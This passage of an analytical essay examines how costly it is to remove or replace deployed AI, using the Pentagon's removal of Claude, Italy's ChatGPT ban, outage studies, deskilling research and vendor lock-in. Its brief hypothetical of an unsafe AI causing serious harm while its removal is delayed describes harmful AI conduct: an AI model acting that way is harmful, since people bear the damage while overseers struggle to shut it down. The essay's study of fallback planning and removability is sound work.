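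The replacement also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Kahn told Scientific American that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. If so, the Pentagon's slow approval process for all software may account for much of the seven months. A company without classified networks might make the same change much faster.

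Users also had to learn new habits. Someone who has worked with Claude for months knows which requests it handles badly and which answers need checking. Kahn worried that in the first months people would check for Claude's mistakes and miss the different ones the new model made. These errors don't appear on any invoice, and none of the published accounts estimates how many occurred.

Removal was also harder because the department did not know everywhere it was using Claude. It ordered contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court later considered whether a narrower ban would have been enough, and accepted that a "clean break" avoided the delay and expense of examining every use by every major contractor. The difficulty of identifying harmless uses was therefore a reason to ban them all. An organisation that kept a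 list of where it used each model would have had more choices.

### Easy and hard cases

Trump's order also covered civilian agencies, some of which had much less trouble. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* collected their accounts in early March. The table compares these agencies with the Defense Department.

| Agency | Use of Claude | Alternative | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
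| Treasury | Coding, by roughly 100 engineers | Tools from OpenAI and Google | Migration "proceeded easily" |
| State | A chatbot with thousands of users | Other models in the same chatbot | Removing Claude |
| Office of Personnel Management | Drafting, summarising and decision support, still on trial | Old methods still in use | Stopped shortly after the order |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned | None evident | Promised to meet the six-month limit |
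| Health and Human Services | Available across the department | Divisions told to look for some | Switched off temporarily at once |
| Defense | Intelligence, planning, coding and Maven | Rival models that needed security approval | Finished after about 220 days |

The number of users does not seem to have determined how hard Claude was to replace. The State Department's chatbot served thousands of people, but it already ran on several models, and a source who knew the system told FedScoop that the order vindicated this design. Staff used it to summarise, draft and translate, which many models can do. Gamereactor's *Defense contractors move to drop Anthropic AI after Trump ban* reports that Lockheed Martin, the weapons maker, also expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single AI supplier. Michael himself said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model.

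Lacking an alternative also mattered less where few people depended on the system. NASA had no obvious substitute for its two chatbots, but one was a pilot and the other was only planned. The Office of Personnel Management had just begun adopting Claude and expected the removal to have no effect on its work. Both agencies presumably still had their old ways of working in place.

The closest comparison is between programmers at the Treasury and at the Pentagon, since both groups used Claude Code. The Treasury's spokesman reported an easy move, while a senior Pentagon official said that losing the tool had frustrated developers. The difference may be partly due to what they had built. Code written by Claude keeps running after Claude is removed, so an engineer who used it only to write code just needs another assistant. An agent that sends questions to Claude stops working until someone rebuilds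 it and tests it with another model. Organisations may therefore find it easier to change suppliers if they use AI only to write software than if their software needs a model to run.

This fits the evidence, but the comparison is too weak to prove it. The Pentagon had customised workflows, classified networks, a single model and a war, any of which might have made removal difficult. No agency had customised workflows without classified networks, so we can't tell how many of the 220 days each accounted for, and the approvals could have taken nearly all of them.

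The civilian accounts also date from the first days after the order, and mostly come from spokespeople for agencies whose leaders had to support it. FedScoop did not measure whether the Treasury's engineers worked as fast with the new tools. The civilian agencies never had to finish removing Claude, because Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, four weeks after Trump's order. MeriTalk explained in April that only agencies outside the Defense Department could continue working with Anthropic, because an appeals court had refused to suspend the Pentagon's separate exclusion. We therefore don't know whether NASA would have met the deadline or what Health and Human Services would have found once its divisions had listed their dependencies.

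The price also makes the comparison less typical. Anthropic had offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 a year each, although FedScoop could not establish how many had accepted. The "invest then harvest" model predicts a very low starting price. An agency that paid $1 saved almost nothing by leaving, so its continuing loss from the removal was nearly the whole value of the service. An agency paying a commercial price would have had more reason to welcome the order.

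### The lawsuit and the war

Anthropic went to court soon after the order, and its chance of winning gave staff a reason to wait. If a judge or a settlement cancelled the order, anyone who had migrated early would have spent the money for nothing and might have to spend more to return. Reuters found officials and contractors weighing whether to move quickly to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it later.

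They had some grounds for this. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down one of the two legal designations the government had used against Anthropic. But on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude. Ten days later the department announced the end of its use of Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues from the court's record that it will probably grant the request. No court had reversed the exclusion by 20 November.

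Because staff deliberately delayed, the technical work could have taken less than 220 days. If they had known that no reversal was coming, they might have started in earnest in March. The same would apply to any removal order that users disliked and expected to overturn, including one aimed at an unsafe AI.

The war could have lengthened or shortened the timetable. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, so the department had to change its intelligence tools while it was using them to fight. This made any interruption more harmful and gave commanders a reason to keep the tools that worked. But the war may also have brought money, attention and faster approvals for the replacements.

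The department had told the courts that Claude endangered national security, but according to BBC and Reuters sources, it kept using Claude in military operations during the war. Its leaders evidently thought that losing the tool immediately would be worse than keeping it for some months. If an AI were likely to cause serious harm within months, a similar delay would give it time to do so.

### Replacement by other AI

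Nearly all of this was replacement in the sense used here. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed terms with xAI, Google and six other companies, as Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a policy brief for Congress. On 31 August officials announced that ChatGPT and Grok would join Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than either.

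If he is right, agencies continued to lose little by leaving Claude and may even have gained. Others disagreed. In March one contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September an official told Vincent that with Claude at home they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the portal's restrictions, such as the lack of access to email and the inability to build agents, and did not claim that Claude itself was twelve times better than its rivals.

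Going without language models altogether would have been a much bigger change. According to GZERO, the models let the US military process five times as many targets a day. If analysts' time was the limit, a team of 20 would have had to grow to 100 to keep up that rate by hand. The figure doesn't measure accuracy, and the military may have been better off not processing some of the additional targets, but it gives an idea of how much work the department would have had to drop or hire people to do.

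The only direct evidence about removal comes from one Pentagon official, who said in March that some people who had used Claude to search large datasets were doing it by hand again, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. They could do so because the department had used Claude for less than two years, and its staff still had the older tools and remembered how to use them. The official considered the change wasteful but did not say how much longer the work took or how many more mistakes people made.

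## What happens when people lose access to AI

Many people besides the Pentagon staff who went back to Excel have suddenly lost an AI tool, and researchers have measured the effect on their work. In most cases, they lost access for only hours or days. The results are relevant to L, the continuing loss after removal, and to how well the fallback still works.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and its maker, OpenAI, blocked Italian users until 28 April. ChatGPT was four months old, so this evidence comes from early in its adoption, when programmers could easily remember working without it. The ban cut off the whole country at once, so researchers can compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries.

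Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. The 50% figure covers only releases, which are packaged versions of programs for others to download, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day, 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban lowered the Italian share by about 1.2 percentage points.

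Fewer than 1,000 Italians in the sample listed an organisation, so about a dozen fewer of them published a release each day. Given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Broader measures of activity showed no statistically significant change, and users who listed no organisation showed none on any measure.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper the following year. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and recorded whether each user did any productive work on GitHub on each of four workdays before and after the ban began. They found no overall effect on output, except that Italians resolved fewer issues (bug reports and change requests). Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to do productive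 work in the first two business days of the ban. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes.

The first paper also found no clear fall in the broader measures, so the two papers' results conflict less than their headlines do. If programmers postponed releases for two days while they looked for a way around the ban, releases could fall by half without any change in how many people worked on their code.

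The improvement among less experienced users is more surprising. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving them code with errors they could not spot, or that it had distracted them.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and counted new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the ban. Output from the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

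The longer period cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues found the largest weekly fall, about 8%, in the first week, when the 2024 paper found no overall effect. Their different measures may explain some of it. A beginner who works on five days instead of four but makes half as many changes looks more productive by days worked and less productive by number of changes. Neither measure shows how useful the code is. Someone who pastes in faulty AI code and then repairs it can record more changes than someone who writes it correctly the first time.

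### How many Italians really lost access

Some Italians kept using ChatGPT by means of a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The 2023 paper found that searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day of the ban. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entrances to an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week. If a is the fraction of developers who used ChatGPT and c is the fraction of those who got around the ban,

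measured fall = a × (1 − c) × fall among those who lost access.

All three studies therefore probably understate the effect on people who actually lost ChatGPT. This formula also gives a rough check on the 6.4%. Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which developers with a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks. Losing a gain of that size would cut a developer's output by about 21%, so about 31% of developers would have to lose ChatGPT for overall output to fall by 6.4%. If half of all users got around the ban, 62% of developers must have been using ChatGPT beforehand, which seems high for a product four months old. Either losing ChatGPT cut users' output by more than 21%, or part of the 6.4% has another cause.

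Bonabi and colleagues repeated the analysis for the first week alone to check whether VPNs had distorted their results, and got similar estimates. They assumed that few people would have started using a VPN so soon, but the jump in searches on the first working day makes this assumption doubtful.

The studies also disagree about which alternatives people could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues cite later European launch dates for both. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, remained available throughout. Output fell by about 5% in projects in languages Copilot fully supported and by about 8% in others, a difference too small to show that many people switched to Copilot.

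Investors apparently expected the ban to hurt businesses. WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes a working paper that used the relative stock-market value of Italian firms during the ban to measure its impact, and reported a negative effect. But share prices reflect expectations, and nobody knew at the time whether the ban would last a month or several years.

### Four days without language models

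By the mid-2020s, some people had organised much more of their work around AI. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea to stop using language models for four consecutive working days. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. They wrote at least five entries a day in an online diary, recording when they felt the urge to use a model, and gave interviews of about an hour afterwards. Anyone who found it hard to abstain could install a browser extension that blocked the services.

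Participants often had trouble finding information. They went back to Google but found it tiring to keep rewording their searches, and the DJ decided looking up some equipment was no longer worth the time. One student gave up organising information, and another sent a professor unpolished English messages. The English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime because finding materials took much longer. Others put tasks off until the study ended.

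Participants were reluctant to ask other people for help because they thought asking would be a burden, although two of those who did ask found people more helpful than the models. Some also said they understood their work better without AI and felt it was more their own.

One undergraduate said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study may therefore have missed the tasks for which people depended on AI most. It also included only ten people, all chosen for their heavy use, so it cannot show how common these problems are. Participants knew they could use AI again on the fifth day, so postponing work was sensible. An organisation that removed AI permanently would have to do the work some other way or drop it.

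### What stops during an outage

Outages interrupt everyone who uses a service, so researchers can study them without relying on volunteers. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that investors traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down. The study covered eight outages between February and August 2023, averaging about two hours, according to SUFE's *Generative AI and the stock market*. SMU, the researchers' university, put the fall at roughly 10% of average trading volume. Like the Italian studies, this one concerns an early stage of adoption, and some investors may only have delayed their trades.

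Some later outages are less informative than others. When Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, failed in November 2025, ChatGPT went down along with other services, so any drop in people's output that day could have had several causes.

In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) built a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026 and used it to study automated trading on Ethereum, a public ledger that also runs programs. Traders write programs that, for example, buy a digital token on one exchange and immediately sell it for slightly more on another. The ledger records when traders release new programs and when existing programs trade.

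On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 33% below normal. It was 34% below normal two days later and 23% above normal the day after that. Traders may have been catching up on delayed work, but the rise is not statistically significant. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal.

During outages, existing programs kept trading between exchanges at 99% of their usual rate. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral fell, but Wu could not establish whether the outages caused this, because such sales come in bursts when prices move.

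Traders seem to use AI to write these programs but not to run them. The programs have to act within milliseconds, while a request to a language model takes seconds. This supports the distinction suggested by the Treasury and Pentagon programmers, but it is not evidence about software that needs a model to run.

Wu's registry lists 303 disruptions at Anthropic and 175 at OpenAI over about 22 months, each lasting between an hour and a day. Such frequent interruptions give organisations a reason to arrange a second supplier, which makes the first easier to replace. They give less reason to keep people who can do the work without AI, because the service normally returns within a day.

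The suspension of Claude Fable 5 lasted much longer, about 18 days, but it came soon after Anthropic launched the model in June 2026. Customers had had little time to build workflows around it and were still familiar with whatever they had used in May. The suspension therefore resembles the removal of NASA's pilot chatbot more than the removal of Claude from Maven. Its length alone is weak evidence of what an equally long suspension would do after customers had relied on a model for several years.

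### Skills that fade

Using AI does not always make people worse at working without it. Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies. Agents who had used the assistant for several months kept their faster pace during outages. They had apparently learned from its suggestions, which they could use, edit or ignore.

An AI that does part of the user's job may have a different effect. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks suspicious areas on the screen. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into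 cancer.

The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, was observational, so something other than lost skill could have caused the fall. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without AI in the first period. Since the AI was supposed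 to improve detection, this suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed too.

The doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. If their skill really declined in three months despite that much practice, occasional exercises would be a poor way to maintain the ability to work without AI. But the speed of the decline is a reason to doubt that lost skill explains all of it. The study did not test whether the doctors' detection rate recovered after a period without AI.

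Research on airline pilots suggests that some skills last longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 pilots in a flight simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their ability to control the aircraft by hand was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. An insurer that loses access to AI might likewise find that its claims assessors still remember how to fill in the forms but have become worse at noticing suspicious claims.

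### Skills that never form

People who learned a job before AI arrived may need only practice to regain the skill, but people who have always done the job with AI may never have learned it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial with 52 programmers who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers completed short tasks with Trio, half of the group using an AI assistant, and then all took a quiz without AI.

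The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer most needs to catch an AI's mistakes. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score well, while those who let it write the code tended to score badly. However, the researchers did not assign people to these approaches, and more curious programmers may both ask for explanations and learn more.

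The trial was small, lasted one session and tested people immediately afterwards. Some of the gap might disappear over months of work, as programmers run into problems that force them to learn. The gap might also grow with AI agents that complete whole tasks, because they leave the programmer less to do than the assistant in the trial did. The research came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

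Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect in an earlier experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The way an organisation sets up AI for new staff could therefore affect how quickly it loses the ability to work without AI.

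The Italian evidence seems to conflict with this. Bonabi and colleagues found that developers started using 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, and concluded that ChatGPT helps people acquire skills. But the estimate is statistically weak, and developers may have used new languages without learning them, since ChatGPT may have written the code. Programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial also completed working programs with Trio, but the quiz showed that some had learned much less than others.

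### Why missing skills take longer to restore

Organizations lose their experts over years, as trained staff leave. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims assessors who learned the job before AI. Each year 8% of the remaining members of this group leave, and their replacements learn to do the job only with AI. If the insurer then removes AI, the original assessors need two months of practice to work without it, while the replacements need three years of training. Each experienced assessor can train two people at a time.

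| Years with AI | Assessors who once did the job unaided | Time until all 100 can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 3 years |
| 5 | 66 | 3 years |
| 10 | 43 | 3 years |
| 20 | 19 | 6 years |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores assessors who leave during the training. If the insurer lost access to AI after one year, 92 assessors would be back at work within two months, and it could manage while it trained the other eight. After ten years, fewer than half its assessors would be working for most of three years, and they would also be teaching. After 20 years, there would be too few teachers to train everyone at once, so the insurer would need a second round of training. It would be in much the same position as the agencies whose COBOL programmers are retiring.

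An outage in the first year would reveal almost none of this, because nearly everyone could still do the job. The insurer might conclude that its fallback was good and stop paying to maintain it. Skills could fade within months, as the colonoscopy study suggests, but practice may restore them fairly quickly. A shortage of people who ever had the skill appears later and takes at least one full training period to correct.

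### From days to a permanent loss

Short losses of access to AI can show which tasks depend on it and whether people currently have a fallback. They are a poor guide to the effects of permanent removal, because an organisation can postpone work for a few days.

Suppose a team receives 100 cases a day and can handle all of them with AI but only 60 without it. A four-day outage leaves the team with 160 unfinished cases. If it can do 110 a day with overtime once the AI returns, it clears the backlog in 16 working days. Customers wait longer, but the team loses no cases. If the team lost the AI permanently, the backlog would grow by 40 cases every day until the team hired two-thirds more people, found another way to work faster or turned some cases away.

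Removing AI can also look more harmful in the first days than it would over a longer period. People spend time looking for workarounds, as the Italian programmers probably did, and have not had time to reorganise. Over several months they could regain old skills, buy conventional software or stop doing tasks that were worthwhile only with AI. The daily loss might then shrink, although the organisation would have to pay for the adjustment.

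These studies also don't measure how fast removal costs grow. An organisation could estimate its own rate by doing part of its work without AI for a month each year, and recording speed and errors separately for staff who joined before and after the AI. A month is long enough that people couldn't just postpone tasks until the AI came back. If the newer staff did much worse than the longer-serving staff every year, the organisation would know that its ability to work without AI depended on the latter, and could start training replacements before they left.

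## Which features make deployed AI hard to replace

Few organisations test how well they would manage without AI, so people often judge dependence from surveys of how many organisations use it. These surveys show that AI is spreading quickly, but they are weak evidence of how hard it would be to replace. Better evidence comes from cases where a vendor withdraws a model and its customers have to switch.

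### How fast AI is spreading

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI in any of their business functions. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031. The wording of the question greatly affects the result. Until late 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about a tenth of firms said yes.

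Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. In its 2025 edition, McKinsey counted a company as scaling agents if it was expanding their use in even one business function.

Neither question measures dependence. A shop owner who drafts advertisements with a chatbot and an insurer that pays claims by AI both count as users, although the shop owner could stop tomorrow. Profits are a poor guide too. The share of companies telling McKinsey that AI had affected their operating profit stayed at 37%, but a company can depend on a system that may have no visible effect on its profit, such as payroll software.

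Zapier, which sells software that connects business applications, asked 542 American executives about losing their main AI vendor. According to eCommerceNews' *Zapier survey warns of AI vendor lock-in in enterprises* (2026), 74% said it would disrupt daily operations or leave their organisation unable to function, and only 6% said they could stop using the vendor without disruption. This question comes closer to measuring dependence, but the 74% includes both brief disruptions and complete stoppages. Zapier also has a commercial interest in making companies worry about relying on one vendor.

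### What happens when a vendor retires a model

Most companies use language models that run on the vendor's computers. When the vendor retires a model, programs that call it get errors until somebody switches them to another model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and matched 5,139 changes to official retirements. Two coders checked 300 and judged only 62% to be real migrations, so Kim weighted the main results to allow for the false matches.

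Migrations were typically small, but their size depended on how the application used the model. The table covers models that vendors had already shut down.

| Type of application | Changes studied | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and reads the answers | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents that use tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Searches a store of documents | 307 | 7 | 155 |
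| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

In the hand-checked sample, the simplest applications again needed only about seven lines, while the other three types needed between 224 and 411. The gap between simple and complex applications is therefore more reliable than the exact ranking of the complex ones.

Lines of code are a rough measure of cost, because one changed line may require weeks of testing. The sample also omits applications whose owners gave up before completing a migration. And many open-source projects on GitHub don't affect anyone's wages or pension. The study is still the best available evidence that integration affects the cost of replacing a model, because it covers thousands of cases that were not selected for difficulty.

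### Prompts that suit one model

A prompt is the written instruction that an application sends to a model. Developers often refine it by adding a sentence whenever the model makes a mistake. After a year, the prompt may contain dozens of corrections that a different model does not need, and lack corrections for the mistakes that model makes.

Several experiments have tested tuned prompts on other models, with mixed results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts for solving chess puzzles. Of 49 transfers of a tuned prompt to another model, 31 improved that model's results, 16 made them worse and two made no difference. The prompt tuned for a model called Jev helped all seven other models. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but harmed five others.

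In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for a different model lowered accuracy on a language-reasoning test by 1.4% on average. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that such prompts usually still helped, but less than on the model they were tuned for. For one small model in *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), prompts tuned for another model increased variety about two-thirds as much as its own prompts did.

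These experiments mostly compare a model using a prompt borrowed from another model with the same model using a plain prompt or one made for it. A company changing models needs to compare the old and new models on the prompt it already has. The newer model may do better even if that prompt suits it badly.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compares possible replacements for Claude 3 Haiku at Verint, a company that sells customer-service software. Verint had to replace the model in a system that answers questions in about 5.3 million chats a month. Eleven models had passed its internal checks. The team rejected two because they could not reliably produce the format the product required, and others because they were too slow or not clearly more accurate than the old model.

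Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement. The team estimated that Qwen3-32B answered 10 percentage points more of Verint's own test questions correctly than Claude 3 Haiku, with a 90% interval of 4 to 16 points. The old prompt needed only added examples of correctly formatted answers. The team tried to improve the prompt for another finalist, Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with automatic tools, but no version was clearly better than the original.

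Answering questions from supplied documents is a fairly simple job, so other systems may be harder to move to a new model. An average score can also hide new errors. Suppose the old model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 930. The new model may have corrected 80 old mistakes and made 50 new ones, which could all affect the same kind of customer. The blog post *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) describes a study in which Xu and Wu warn about this problem in moves from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet only 4.5% of the GitHub changes in Kim's study had descriptions that mentioned a set of tests.

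Adapting prompts to a new model is also taking less work. The software company Tursio cut the time it needed from a couple of months for its first migration to a couple of weeks later on, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). It had built tests to find which prompts failed on the new model and a guide to fixing them. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that automatic translation matched expert-written prompts with 97% less manual trial and error. Instructions about meaning carried over reliably, but rules about answer format still needed attention.

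Agents are harder to move to another model because small changes in behaviour can add up over many steps. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time completes the whole task correctly about 82% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to about 67%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent cannot recover from them, but they show why a model that looks almost as good in a single answer may be much worse as an agent.

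*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often agents complied after researchers put them under pressure. The rate was 97.1% with Gemma and 93.8% with GLM. A company that had built its checks around Gemma's 2.9% failure rate would face more than twice as many failures after switching to GLM, which failed 6.2% of the time.

### What the vendor stores

Companies can fine-tune a vendor's model, which means training it further on their own examples. The fine-tuning works only with that model, so when the vendor retires it, the company has to start again with another. It has to pay for new training and test the result, and if it deleted its examples, it may have to collect them again.

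Applications that search documents by meaning usually convert each document into a list of numbers called an embedding. Different models produce different numbers, so a company that changes its embedding model has to convert every document again. This is often cheap. Converting ten million documents of 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) each would cost $1,000 at an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens. The company still has to test the new search, but it can switch easily enough if it has the original documents.

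An AI product's memory of past conversations may be hard to move because the customer may have no copy. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue that a firm gains power over users when it can recall a shared history that they cannot reconstruct. Dorri and Zwick give no data and focus mainly on consumers, but a company that replaces its staff's notes with an assistant's memory could be in the same position as those users.

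Losing even part of the record of its earlier work can make an AI agent fail. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, deleted single early observations from 100 synthetic records of agents' work. The agents' success rate fell from 100% to between 0 and 1%. This is an extreme case, because real tasks may repeat important information more often.

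If the customer does have the history, moving it costs little. A new vendor has to process the whole history once, while the old vendor can reuse earlier calculations. In a test with 65,536 tokens on a laptop, Lu and colleagues found that a first request took 48 seconds and a repeated one took 0.2 seconds. The first request cost 237 times as much, but still less than a tenth of a cent, and later requests to the new vendor would be cheap too. Commercial models are larger and cost more to run, but a new vendor still has to process each full history only once.

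Access to the history therefore seems more important than the cost of processing it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that vendor-hosted memory and document stores raise switching costs, while the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, lowers them. A company could use the standard for every connection and still be unable to move its stored memory to another vendor.

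### Users that nobody knows about

Old benefit systems are hard to replace partly because nobody knows who uses their output. Machine learning adds a further difficulty, which D. Sculley and colleagues at Google called "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). In ordinary software, engineers try to separate components so that they can change one without affecting the others. A machine-learning model mixes its inputs together, so changing one can alter how the model uses the rest.

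Undeclared consumers, which are programs or teams that use a model's output without the model's owner knowing, can also make a model hard to replace. Suppose an insurer's AI gives each claim a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and saves it in a shared database. The fraud team starts investigating every claim that scores above 80. Out of 10,000 claims a month, the old model puts 500 in that range. A replacement that ranks claims equally well but gives higher scores might put 1,200 there. The engineers who tested it would have seen nothing wrong, but the fraud team would have more than twice as many claims to investigate.

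Another team may have built a second model to correct the first one's mistakes, for example by lowering its scores for elderly customers. If the first model's replacement doesn't make those mistakes, the corrections introduce new ones. Sculley and colleagues called a chain of such models a correction cascade, and pointed out that improving one model in the chain can harm the whole system.

A language model's output can change in ways that no program will reject, whereas a missing field in an old payment file often causes a visible failure. Even a complete failure can go unnoticed. In about 8% of the real migrations that Kim's coders checked, the application hid the error after the vendor shut down the model. One program for identifying dog breeds called every dog a golden retriever, so its answers looked plausible but were mostly wrong.

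The 2015 paper drew on experience at Google and did not estimate how common these problems were. More recent evidence is not much stronger. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, note that AI products now often combine models, data and services from several firms, with little documentation of what depends on what. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports an IBM survey of 1,000 executives, the great majority of whom did not fully understand their organisation's AI dependencies. IBM sells services in this area, and executives may know less about them than their engineers do.

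Undeclared consumers are probably the feature most likely to make replacement harder each year, because people can add them without asking anyone. An organisation can limit them by requiring teams to request access to the output. The resulting list of teams would also help it remove the AI, since the same teams would need a new source of scores whether the AI was replaced or removed.

### Approval, interruptions and notice

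Some organisations cannot use a new model until somebody has approved it. Verint considered only models that had passed checks for bias, privacy, licensing, cost and availability in the regions its customers use. The Pentagon needed security approval for Claude's replacements. Approval may take as long when switching an application to a new model requires six new lines of code as when it requires 700, so an organisation can save a lot of time by approving a second model before it needs one.

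The approval may not carry over even between two suppliers of the same model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and many firms sell access to the same one. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that suppliers of the same model differed in speed, how much text they accepted and how they reported errors.

An AI system is also harder to replace when the job it does can't stop for long. Kim estimates that 82% of migrations happened after the old model had shut down, and the median came 39 days late. Many owners could evidently leave an application broken or unused for weeks. A benefits agency could not, so it would have to build and test the replacement while the old system was still running. It would have more freedom if its staff could do the work by hand for a month, so a fallback can make a system easier to replace as well as to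 remove.

Customers also need enough notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days before it retires a public model, and OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available ones. According to Kim, 89% of migrations away from retired Anthropic models came after the shutdown, compared with about 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building agents that closed after a year's notice. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice reduces the odds of missing the deadline by about 60%. For example, if 80% of customers would have missed the deadline, about 60% would still miss it with twice the notice.

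The notice period may not explain the whole difference. Leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code rather than just changing a model's name, so developers may have planned ahead. The estimate also relies on only 13 retirements. But a customer like Tursio, which once needed a couple of months to migrate, would have no time to spare with 60 days' notice.

Kshirsagar argues in *Lifespan of AI Chips* that large vendors can follow the "invest then harvest" pattern, with multi-year contracts adding to the cost of leaving. Kshirsagar also says the opposite could happen, with interfaces becoming standard and customers choosing mainly on price. There is no data yet on which is happening.

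### Why AI may be easier to replace than COBOL

A company can send an English prompt to almost any language model and get an answer, whereas its COBOL code must be translated before it can run in another programming language. The new model's answer may be worse, but the company can test it on the first day. Many companies also route requests through software that can send them to different vendors. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) suggests that such software may reduce switching costs over time, with lock-in remaining where a product relies on one model's special features or on fine-tuning.

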